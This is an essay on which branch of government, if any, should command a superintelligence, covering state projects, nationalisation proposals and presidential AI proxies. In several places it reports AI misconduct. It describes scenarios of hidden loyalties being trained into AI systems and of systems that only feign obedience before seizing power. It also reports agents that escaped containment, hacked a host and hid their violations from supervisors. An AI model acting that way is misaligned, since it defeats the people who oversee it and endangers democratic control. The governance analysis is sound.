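# Which Branch of Government Should Command a Superintelligence

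## What it would mean for a state to command a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans and human institutions at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies lead the effort to build one. Some writers and officials think a state should build it instead, or take over what the companies produce. If a state did so and the system followed its orders, someone in that state would have to give them. That could be a president or prime minister, the legislature, the armed forces, an agency set apart from daily politics, a ruling party, or several of these together.

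As of December 2026, no government commands a superintelligence, and no company or state has announced that it has one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) treats superintelligence as a future development. It may never arrive. Surveys consistently find that AI researchers expect machines may match or pass human performance within decades, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that this shows only that many researchers take the possibility seriously.

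Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) requires AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by the American legislators Sanders and Casar, would cover systems that only "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system as good as a competent analyst gives a government the equivalent of more analysts, while one far more capable than the best institutions gives its commander plans that nobody else could have drawn up and perhaps nobody else can check. Most of the argument over command concerns the more capable kind.

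### Command, ownership and regulation

Commanding a superintelligence means having the recognised authority to give it orders that it will carry out. If a defence minister told the system to find and close every security hole in the national power grid, and it did so on the minister's authority, the minister would be commanding it. A state can own or regulate an AI system without commanding it.

In June 2026, the United States regulated two AI models without commanding them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. It also objected that a power to block releases should rest on a statute with a transparent process. The order restricted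 who could use the models but did not direct the models' work, and Anthropic remained in charge of training and running them.

State ownership has so far only been proposed. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the American state to take over the companies. If it did, the Treasury would hold title to the chips and to the model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, but it would still be unclear whether the president, a public board or the old management gave the orders. A government could also command a system that it only rents. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise distinguishes central management of a technology from state ownership of it, and opposes both.

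There are also many possible arrangements short of either. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a March 2025 post about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth), describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each laboratory and unofficially ask to be kept informed. The threat of prosecution under existing export laws would back the request. Such arrangements would give a government influence over a company and might later grow into command.

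### The powers that make up command

Commanding a superintelligence involves at least six powers, and a constitution could give each one to a different person or institution.

| Power | What its holder decides | A body that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing standing instructions | The general rules the system must follow until someone changes them | The legislature, by statute |
| Giving operational orders | What the system does in a particular case | A president, prime minister or military commander |
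| Deciding access | Who may use the system, and for what | A ministry or licensing body |
| Changing the system | How engineers train, alter or replace it | A technical agency |
| Shutting it down | When it stops, wholly or in part | A court, or a committee of the legislature |
| Appointing people | Who does all of these jobs, and who can dismiss them | The chief executive, with the legislature's consent |

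Democracies already divide authority over armies this way. In the United States, Congress funds the forces and writes the laws that govern them, the president commands them, and the Senate confirms senior officers.

When standing instructions conflict with operational orders, the outcome depends on somebody's rule about which takes priority. AI companies already write standing instructions, known as model specs, that describe how a model should behave. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical army that buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances, this gap in their instructions would lead the robots to carry out illegal orders, even if no official had chosen that result.

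The events of June 2026 suggest that control over access is more than an administrative detail. Two weeks after the American order, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the government was restoring access for selected firms. By 1 July, it was ready to lift the controls, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). For those weeks, the executive branch could choose which businesses could use an exceptionally capable machine, even though it did not command the machine itself.

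The power to change the system may matter most, because whoever holds it can undo the others. Another of Forethought's invented scenarios shows how. In 2030 the American government gathers advanced AI development into a single project under one director. The director replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including those the military deploys. The president keeps the formal right to give orders throughout. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, the director sends combat robots to surround the White House. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely such events are, but it does show that the right to give orders is useful only if the system has been trained to follow them.

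Shutting down a superintelligence would be difficult even if it were perfectly obedient. Once the tax office, the hospitals and the air defences run on it, shutting it down would damage the country. This makes it easy to ignore a threat of shutdown from the body that controls the switch.

Control over appointments also matters, because a president who can dismiss the head of the technical agency at any time has a fair amount of influence over how the agency trains the superintelligence, whatever duties the statute gives the agency. The extent of that influence depends on the system of government.

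### Branches of government and independent agencies

Most states divide their work among three branches. The legislature makes laws and approves spending, the executive carries out the law and runs the ministries and armed forces, and the courts settle disputes about what the law requires. One-party states such as China have the same institutions, but the ruling party directs them.

Democracies differ in how the executive gains and loses power. In a presidential system, such as that of the United States, the president and the legislature win office in separate elections and serve fixed terms. The legislature can refuse the president money or laws, but it can remove him only through an exceptional procedure such as impeachment. In a parliamentary system, such as that of the United Kingdom, the prime minister governs because a majority in parliament supports the government, and falls if it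 loses that support.

Giving command to the chief executive would mean different things in presidential and parliamentary systems. A president in command of a superintelligence might face a hostile legislature that had no quick way to remove him. A prime minister would usually face a friendly legislature, which would be a weaker check from day to day but could end the government in a single vote.

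An independent agency, such as a central bank, is a public body whose heads the chief executive cannot dismiss at will. Legislatures create these agencies when they want to limit how much the winners of the last election can influence a decision.

The category has just shrunk in the United States. From 1914 Congress allowed presidents to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, the president's dismissal of a commissioner without any such cause, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that the decision overturned the precedent that had let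 Congress protect such officials. On the same day the Court preserved the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors. Many bodies that Americans still call independent therefore no longer meet the definition, and a Congress that wanted to place a superintelligence beyond the president's control would have far fewer options than it had a year earlier.

### Principals and agents

Economists and political scientists call someone who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. The agent often knows more than the principal about the task and about how hard the agent is working. Principals respond to this problem with inspections, reports, rewards and the threat of dismissal.

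Government is a chain of principal-agent relations. Voters delegate to politicians, who delegate to officials, who give orders to soldiers and clerks. A superintelligence would be at the bottom of the chain, and its commander would be in the middle, as the machine's principal and the public's agent. An obedient machine would serve its commander, but its obedience wouldn't make the commander serve the public. It might even make that less likely, since a commander with a perfectly obedient machine has less need of anyone else's goodwill. The machine's principal is also not always the person in the official post. Forethought also uses "principal" for the person whom a secretly loyal system serves, and the public may never have heard of that person.

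An obedient superintelligence would still know more than its commander. The commander might receive honest answers to every question and still be unable to judge them, or might not think to ask an important question.

### The assumption that the machine obeys

Asking which branch should command a superintelligence assumes that the system would carry out orders as its commander meant them and stay open to correction and shutdown. Present methods cannot guarantee this. Researchers usually divide the difficulty into two problems, as *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) does. The control problem is whether humans could contain or switch off a system more capable than themselves, and the alignment problem is whether its goals would stay consistent with human values. Obedience is a weaker requirement than good values, because an obedient system would carry out even a wicked order. Law offers little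 help, since licences, liability and sanctions all depend on a state that can compel compliance, and a superintelligence might foresee and defeat the attempt.

Today's much weaker systems already disobey. In 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke out of containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it. One incident does not prove that obedience is unattainable, but it shows that a system can understand an instruction and still disobey it.

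The head of Anthropic writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the model's alignment. If Amodei is right, the choice of commander affects whether a state could keep control of a superintelligence at all, because whoever was in charge of a state project would decide whether to hold the model back, and some candidates would be in more of a hurry than others.

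If the assumption fails outright and the state cannot control the system, it does not matter which branch commands it, because a president or a parliament would be commander in name only. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that this failure would be permanent, with no way to regain control or change the system's goals afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues add that one state's loss of control would endanger every other state. The system might instead only appear to obey. Forethought considers a leader who seizes power with the help of such a system and rules until the system takes power for itself. In that case, the choice of commander would matter only until the system took over.

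### Why the choice of commander matters more than for other state powers

States already entrust individuals with terrible powers, including nuclear weapons. But every ruler, even one with nuclear weapons, has needed people to collect taxes, staff ministries and patrol streets, and those people can refuse. Forethought's central argument is that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to administer and a broad workforce to produce, and that this dependence spreads power through society whether or not a constitution does. Soldiers may decline to fire on a crowd. Officials can leak, delay or resign, and taxpayers can force a government to make concessions by refusing to work or pay.

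An obedient superintelligence could do much of that work itself. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, provided each needed no more computation than a human brain. Robots would have to do the physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the economic change as turning capital into labour, so that a state's strength would depend more on its chips and less on the size of its population. A government in that position would have less reason to bargain with its citizens. No regime can be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that permanent loyalty would be far easier to secure from AI supporters.

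The argument has limits. Human refusal has always been an unreliable check, and many soldiers have fired on crowds. Replacing the people who carry out orders would also take years, and Forethought expects pressure to make government systems obey both the law and their leaders. Concentrated power also doesn't necessarily lead to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts disaster from it must explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. With most state powers, one means of correction is that the people who carry out the orders can stop. Without those people, correction has to come from whichever other bodies share command.

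## Proposals for a government-run project, and the case against one

Most people who want a state to build superintelligence have thought more about which country should have it than about who in that country should command it. The American proposals began in 2024 as plans for beating China. By 2026 the debate had turned to who should own the AI companies, but deciding that doesn't determine who would command a superintelligence either.

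### The call for a Manhattan Project

In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he had written an internal memo criticising the company's security. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, the essay that brought the idea of a state project into mainstream debate about national security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from the company Gladstone AI, summarises his argument. AI systems had improved predictably as developers gave them more computation and data. AI would soon take over AI research, and superintelligence might follow before the end of the decade. At some point an attack, an accident or a startling demonstration would alarm the security agencies. The president would then receive plans that had sounded outrageous, even nationalisation.

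The reason for hurry was military. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Aschenbrenner as expecting superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. It also quotes his hope of relying on "the wisdom of the Framers" to settle who would hold that advantage inside the United States. In practice this would probably divide authority over a superintelligence between the president and Congress, as the constitution already divides authority over the armed forces, although the Framers were planning for armies of people, who could refuse orders.

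In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The commission did not say who would command the program. The comparison suggests a military commander, since a general ran the original Manhattan Project for the army, and most members of Congress did not know what they were funding. The commission may not have wanted to copy that arrangement, but anyone who takes the project as a model has to say which parts they would change. A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the idea was gaining influence in American politics but had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy.

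### Gladstone AI's plan

Harris and Harris published the most detailed plan in April 2025, after a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and executives, constitutional lawyers and people who build data centres. In November 2024 they toured a large data centre with former special forces operators, who found a way to disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000. Much of the study concerns similar weaknesses. Outsiders can't check many of the claims, because most interviewees are anonymous and whole passages are blacked out in the published version. People who have spent their careers protecting secrets may also be inclined to favour a guarded state project.

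After speaking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, Harris and Harris concluded that if a single department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. The department has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and the control of nuclear materials, and it can sustain bigger projects than the Pentagon's research agency can. Yet most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running the project from day to day, because frontier AI moves too fast and needs quick, confident bets on people and money.

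Harris and Harris would therefore limit the department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI, and the integrity of the chain of command. The AI companies would build the AI as partners.

This plan specifies who would own the system but leaves open who would command it, as Harris and Harris more or less admit. The president can dismiss the energy secretary, so the president would have the final say over the department's leadership. But most of the people who trained the system and typed its instructions would still work for companies.

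Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending in 2025 at $300 billion, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and doubt that the government could pay for everything. Under their plan, investors would fund improvements in capability and take a share of the profits from any model that the project could sell safely. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Harris and Harris want Congress to provide this as "no-year" money, which does not lapse at the end of the fiscal year. They concede that Congress would give up some of its power by doing so. The annual budget is the legislature's most regular opportunity to stop a programme it dislikes.

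Harris and Harris begin their chapter on the chain of command by supposing that the project has built a superintelligence, kept it from thieves and learned to control it. A handful of people would then control the most powerful technology ever made. One of them might be a political appointee on a four-year term, who could end up with more power than any leader in history, though nobody had appointed them with that in mind. The group has to stay small because each extra person might leak information. Checks on the group's power would take time to design and would slow the work down, and Harris and Harris expect a race with China. But they don't think anyone could add the checks later, since the people in control of the superintelligence could use it to deceive or persuade whoever tried to restrain them. The AI systems built along the way pose a similar problem, since some may become able to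 persuade or compel their own operators.

One proposal uses the command of nuclear weapons as a model. Specialists consulted for it said that the chain of command does not always begin with the president. In some circumstances, base commanders or similar officers have delegated authority to launch, subject to further checks, because a response has to be fast. A superintelligence project could likewise let cyber operators make a narrow set of urgent decisions and refer the rest to someone with more democratic accountability.

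The comparison works less well for the content of orders, because an officer with a nuclear weapon decides little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while someone at the controls of a superintelligence can ask for anything that can be put into words. Codes and keys can prove that an order came from the right person, but they can't show that the instructions are within that person's authority. Harris and Harris ask how a project should validate the prompts its operators enter, and leave the question to whoever designs the project.

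They also leave other questions open. How many people must sign off on a major decision, and which decisions are major? Who tests the members of the chain of command for signs of duress or foreign influence? How could the project remove a compromised leader through a procedure that the leader couldn't subvert? How would the project stay answerable to elected representatives? These are the main questions a law on command would have to settle.

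Harris and Harris make firmer proposals about how information reaches overseers. They want overseers to talk constantly and directly to the project's technical researchers, because dozens of people in government and at AI companies told them that some of the companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. They would protect whistleblowers and impose a duty to report problems. If a model became persuasive enough, they would forbid anyone on the project to query it alone.

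### Public stakes and nationalisation in 2026

In June 2026 the public debate turned to public ownership of shares in AI companies. In a newspaper article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders asked who would "own and control that future". On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

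Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million and put the stock into a public fund (Roll Call, 2026). His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

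OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a much smaller transfer, in which each leading AI company would give 5% of its equity to American sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July. Trump was still undecided in the autumn. "I might. Maybe I could do that," he told *TIME*, according to Stan in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (1 October 2026).

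Some on the left wanted to go further than Sanders. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued in July that the case for taking more than half was stronger than most people realised. In August, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they proved financially unviable in the market. They thought the laboratories would be valuable to society even if the businesses failed.

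Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would nationalise the industry without waiting for a failure or paying for the shares. His advice on compensating the owners was to "Give them $20 and bus fare". He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, and also complains that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State". The question of command is therefore awkward for him, because nationalisation would give the weapon to the government that those security agencies serve.

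The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence, so nobody would command one. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to monitor advanced systems throughout their lives and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, adds that companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. He considered the bill unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. The department would be a regulator with a very strong power to shut systems down, but if Congress ever lifted the ban, the department would be an obvious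 candidate to run whatever came next.

### Why a shareholding is not command

Shareholders elect directors and vote on certain large decisions. The directors appoint managers, who direct the engineers who train the model and write its standing instructions. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would be several steps removed from the model, and its vote would be too small to decide much. It would receive dividends and perhaps some inside information.

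Sanders's June bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would bring far more influence by taking 50% of every class of share, including the special classes with extra votes that founders often use to keep control of a company. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, notes that the commission would exercise all the fund's voting rights and choose its representatives on each company's board. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), which supports Sanders's goals but favours another way of reaching them, quotes him as wanting "an equal representation" on those boards.

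With exactly half the board's votes, the commission could defeat any motion that needs a majority but couldn't pass one alone. It could therefore stop a company from releasing a model. To have a model do something, such as search for weaknesses in the power grid, it would need to win support from the other half of the board, which would then have to instruct the chief executive. The commission would still have no operators or recognised authority over the system, and in an emergency it would have to call a board meeting. It would share the power of appointment and could veto some uses. It is also less certain, since the Supreme Court's ruling of 29 June, whether the president could dismiss its members at will.

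A government also doesn't need shares to exert control. The American government held none in Anthropic when it issued its export order in June 2026. Public ownership might be worth having for the money, and the dividend is a large part of Sanders's case for it. But it is a slow and indirect way to gain command, unless the owner replaces the management.

### The case against a single national project

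*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Hadshar and Davidson, compares one project with several. A single project would not have to belong to the state. But Hadshar and Davidson expect any AGI project to work closely with the American government, and since there is only one president, fewer projects would mean closer ties with each.

Their main worry is the concentration of power. Rival companies employ people who can detect wrongdoing in a competitor's systems, and have a commercial reason to expose it. Merging the companies would remove many of these outsiders, so a project director who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty would be less likely to get caught. Rivals also have to sell their best systems to keep up with one another. A single project could keep its best system and leave everyone else, including the rest of the government, with something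 weaker, which would make it easier for a small group to stage a coup.

The usual arguments for centralisation are that it would reduce racing and improve security. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merger would leave western companies with less reason to cut corners. Pooling their chips might also lengthen the American lead over China, which would give the United States time to slow down when the work became dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a government that had justified the project as a race would find it hard to tell voters it was pausing. On security, one project would have more money and government help, but it would attract more determined attacks, and if it grew big enough it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. The government could instead require companies to meet high security standards.

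Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect of centralisation very unclear. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because they haven't seen a plan whose checks would still bind the project once it became enormously powerful. They describe their note as rough, and their guess depends on their view that regulation could control the worst racing between companies. Readers who doubt that view have less reason to accept the guess.

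Katzke and Futerman argue against a government-run project while granting its supporters' assumption that superintelligence would let one state overpower any other. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country. Congress and the courts couldn't resist a system powerful enough to defeat China's armed forces. Liberal democracy would survive only as long as a few people were good and competent enough to preserve it. A race would make this worse, because the project would have to be quick and secret, without any public say in its design. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the system would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that outrank its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse an illegal command. In a race, there might not be time to work out what those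 principles should be.

They also use a simple game to argue that a race is not inevitable. If neither state builds superintelligence, each scores 10. If one builds it alone, the builder scores 2 and the other 0. If both race, each scores 1. A state should therefore hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, since 10 is better than 2, and race if it expects its rival to race, since 1 is better than 0. The problem is a lack of trust, which inspections could solve. The numbers are only illustrative, and Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a state races because it fears a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't.

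Harris and Harris disagree with them about whether inspections are realistic. Both pairs think that a project on this scale would be nearly impossible to hide. But Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and that chips able to monitor compliance were years away. The argument about power at home also has a limit. If AI improved gradually and many organisations had nearly equal systems, no state would gain a decisive advantage over the others, and a faction within a state could not so easily gain one over its rivals.

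Writing for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer argues that competitive markets discover which ideas and products work, whereas under nationalisation officials would choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. His objection does not depend on superintelligence, and he applies it both to outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and to "soft" nationalisation, such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He adds that controls on information technologies have historically threatened speech and freedom as well as innovation. He would deal with the risks of AI through broad taxes and general regulation. The argument is a good reason to be wary of government shares in today's companies, and Gladstone's interviewees had similar doubts about the government's competence. It is less persuasive to someone who expects a machine that could overpower an army,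 since they may accept slower innovation to keep that machine out of private hands.

### Whether a private commander would be less accountable

Supporters of a state project can reply that someone will command a superintelligence in any case, and that a company's chief executive would answer to fewer people than a president does. Voters can't remove the head of a company. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders objects to leaving the future of AI to "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs".

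Harris and Harris also found little confidence in the companies' own checks. One former OpenAI researcher told them that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. Harris and Harris thought this oversight would be fine at an ordinary software company but too weak at one trying to build a superintelligence. They added that as AI agents take over research, a few people or even one person could end up controlling a laboratory's most advanced work.

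The reply is persuasive against Thierer, who would leave development to the market. It is less persuasive against Katzke and Futerman, who want states to agree not to race for superintelligence at all and who also think it would be dangerous for a company to control one.

The comparison also depends on what else the commander controls. A company has no army, police force or tax office. If it misuses a powerful system, a separate government can still prosecute its managers or cut off its electricity. A state project would put the system and the prosecutors under the same government. This favours private companies while AI systems are strong but the state is stronger. A company with a system that could defeat the armed forces would no longer need to fear prosecution, and its chief executive would be an unelected ruler. The claim that a private commander would be less accountable is therefore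 hard to rebut for a true superintelligence. It is much less convincing for earlier systems, so a state that took over early would accept the dangers of concentrated power before it had to.

The other common reply is about China. Harris and Harris argue that a superintelligence under the Chinese Communist Party would in practice belong to Xi Jinping, with no checks on its use, while an American project could at least have some. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable if the United States stayed democratic, but doubt that it would. Forethought doubts that centralising would make the United States much more likely to build superintelligence first.

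The remaining option is to design a single project well. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. These rules would disperse some of the power, but a government can reverse its own policies more easily than it can get rid of a competitor. How long the rules lasted would depend on who in the state had the authority to change them and whether the person in command could do so alone.

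## Command by a president or prime minister

The person who already runs the government is the obvious candidate to command a state's superintelligence. This choice would need no new institution. The best arguments for it are much older than computers, and most are American, because the founders of the United States had to decide whether to have a single president.

### Hamilton's case for one person in charge

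The classic defence of a single chief executive is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70*, a March 1788 newspaper essay supporting the proposed US constitution. Hamilton argues that a feeble executive governs badly in practice. A good one needs "energy", and the first ingredient of energy is unity. One person decides faster and keeps secrets better than a group, and larger groups do worse at both. Colleagues of equal rank quarrel, and some oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it. Hamilton thinks such disputes would be most dangerous in war. He objects to a council with a veto almost as strongly as to a pair of presidents.

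A superintelligence makes this argument stronger. If another state's system attacked the power grid, the defenders might have minutes to respond, and the power would be out by the time a committee met the next morning. But Hamilton writes that in a legislature, quick decisions do harm more often than good, because disagreement there encourages caution and restrains the majority. His reasoning therefore supports letting a president give operational orders, but not letting the president write the standing instructions as well.

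Hamilton also thinks that the public can control one person more easily than several. New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and when they made scandalous appointments, each blamed the other, so voters couldn't tell whom to punish. A lone executive can't shift blame this way, and attracts more suspicion. Hamilton considers a small group more dangerous than one person, since a clever leader can unite its members and use their combined influence. His example is the decemvirs, ten Roman officials who usurped power. His objection would apply to the state project that Harris and Harris describe, in which a handful of people would control the system.

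Hamilton adds that an executive is safe in a republic only if it depends on the people and answers to them. If a president typed orders to a machine, fewer people would witness what he did, so the public would find it harder to watch him.

### The unitary executive and the electoral mandate

The American constitution vests "the executive Power" in "a President". Supporters of unitary executive theory infer that all executive authority belongs to one person, who must be able to direct and dismiss everyone who uses it. James Madison told the first Congress in 1789 that this would preserve a "chain of dependence", in which officers of every rank depend on the president and the president depends on the community. The Supreme Court relied on the same reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter*, its June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission.

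Applied to a superintelligence, the argument would go like this:

1. Giving orders to a government's superintelligence is a way of carrying out the law.
2. The constitution gives the whole power of carrying out the law to the president.
3. Anyone who gives the system orders must therefore be the president, or someone whom the president can dismiss.
4. The president answers to the voters, so the system would answer to them too.

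The first premise is too simple, because a superintelligence could also write regulations and decide individual claims, which is close to legislating and judging. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in June, warned in a separate opinion that Congress had given the agencies large legislative and judicial powers and that presidents would now control those as well. He wrote that electoral accountability is a good thing but "cannot be the only thing". The last premise is also incomplete. Americans vote for a president only every four years, and they can't vote out a second-term president, because the constitution forbids a third term.

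The mandate is still a serious argument against giving command to an agency, because nobody votes for the head of an agency. If an expert commander and the public wanted different things from the machine, it's hard to see why the expert's wishes should prevail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Republicans made a similar point about the June ruling, saying it would make the government more accountable to the voters who elect the president. Democrats and some former officials feared that politics would distort regulation of matters such as product safety and nuclear energy.

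An electoral mandate doesn't give a president a stronger claim to command than a legislature has, since voters elect legislators too. It also gives little guidance about particular orders, because a campaign might cover a dozen issues, while a superintelligence could act on thousands that no candidate had mentioned.

### An AI that applies the president's preferences

One response is to have AI work out what the president would want. Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, warns against this in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. He expects AI to strengthen the presidency through five mechanisms: lasting emergency powers, automated enforcement of every law, government messaging that drowns out critics, security systems too secret and opaque to oversee, and an AI proxy that applies the president's preferences throughout the executive branch. He is writing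 about present and near-future AI, and says that none of this requires superintelligence.

A superintelligence acting as the president's proxy would solve an old management problem. An American president has nearly three million employees and too little time to supervise them. Officials delay, misread their instructions or never learn what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

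White House staff would build the proxy by training a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Officials would then run their memos and recommendations through it to see whether they matched the president's priorities. In a stricter version, which Rozenshtein describes in an interview with the law professor Jack Goldsmith (*Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*), officials could not adopt a policy until the model had approved it. Staff would show the president a sample of the model's decisions from time to time and correct the model where the president disagreed.

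The model would also supply opinions the president had never formed. Rozenshtein thinks even the most diligent presidents can attend to only 20 or 30 major issues. The model could check a rule on wetlands permits against the president's energy policy, or guidance on organic labels against his plans for farming. It could have the most effect on routine decisions about individuals, which Rozenshtein estimates make up about 99% of what the executive branch does by volume. He says it would already be easy to build a model that scored every asylum application, and a president could adjust it to refuse or accept almost everyone.

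The nearest real case is much smaller. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, asked federal employees to describe their week's work and set up an open model, Meta's Llama 2, to assess the replies. Rozenshtein's lecture presents this as a working example, but in the interview he says he doesn't know how far the team got. The episode shows that a White House wanted to monitor its workforce with AI, but not that a model can stand in for a president.

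Rozenshtein uses the proxy to attack the argument from the president's electoral mandate. If election entitles the president to control every executive decision, a machine that applies his preferences to millions of them should be the most democratic arrangement possible. Rozenshtein finds this absurd and thinks that officials' independence and dissent may be what prevents tyranny. A committed supporter of the unitary executive could accept the conclusion. Goldsmith asks why anyone should call the result dictatorship if voters chose the president and the AI stayed within the law. Rozenshtein answers that nobody is sure how to make an AI follow the law, and that people should imagine the party they oppose holding the same power.

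Goldsmith also objects that a president may have no stable preferences to copy. On 2 September 2025, American forces struck a boat they suspected of smuggling drugs from Venezuela, then struck it again. President Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guesses that Trump would have ordered it, so long as it didn't get him into trouble. Greater intelligence would help a proxy predict a settled view, but if the president had no view, the machine would be making the decision in his name, which the voters' mandate wouldn't cover.

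Goldsmith also points out that discussion among officials brings out new facts, which can change a president's mind. He suspects a sensible president would want some models trained on an expert defence secretary's judgement instead of the president's own. Rozenshtein concedes much of this. He claims only that AI could follow a president's wishes more closely than human officials do, and he thinks even a 10% gain in presidential power would matter a great deal.

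### A model in the Oval Office

DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, replies that the bigger change would come from sending information up to the president. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, imagines a single model in the Oval Office connected to specialised agents, perhaps one for each cabinet department, that read both secret and public data. His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. With such a model, President Kennedy could have listened to his advisers and then asked it to assess each course of action. DiNapoli thinks presidents are bound to want this, because company bosses and the president's own subordinates already use AI to help them make decisions.

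American law would do little to restrain such a model. Most rules on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president need not obey. Congress could attach conditions to funding, such as requiring a record of the president's questions and the model's answers. The courts might also have to decide how far a president may defer to a machine. Government lawyers have long held that some duties belong to the president alone, including deciding whether to approve a bill. It is unclear whether a president who always followed the model's advice would be performing those duties. The temptation to defer is real. In a survey by the software company SAP, 38% of senior executives said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. DiNapoli adds that a model that tends to flatter its user could create an echo chamber at the top of the government.

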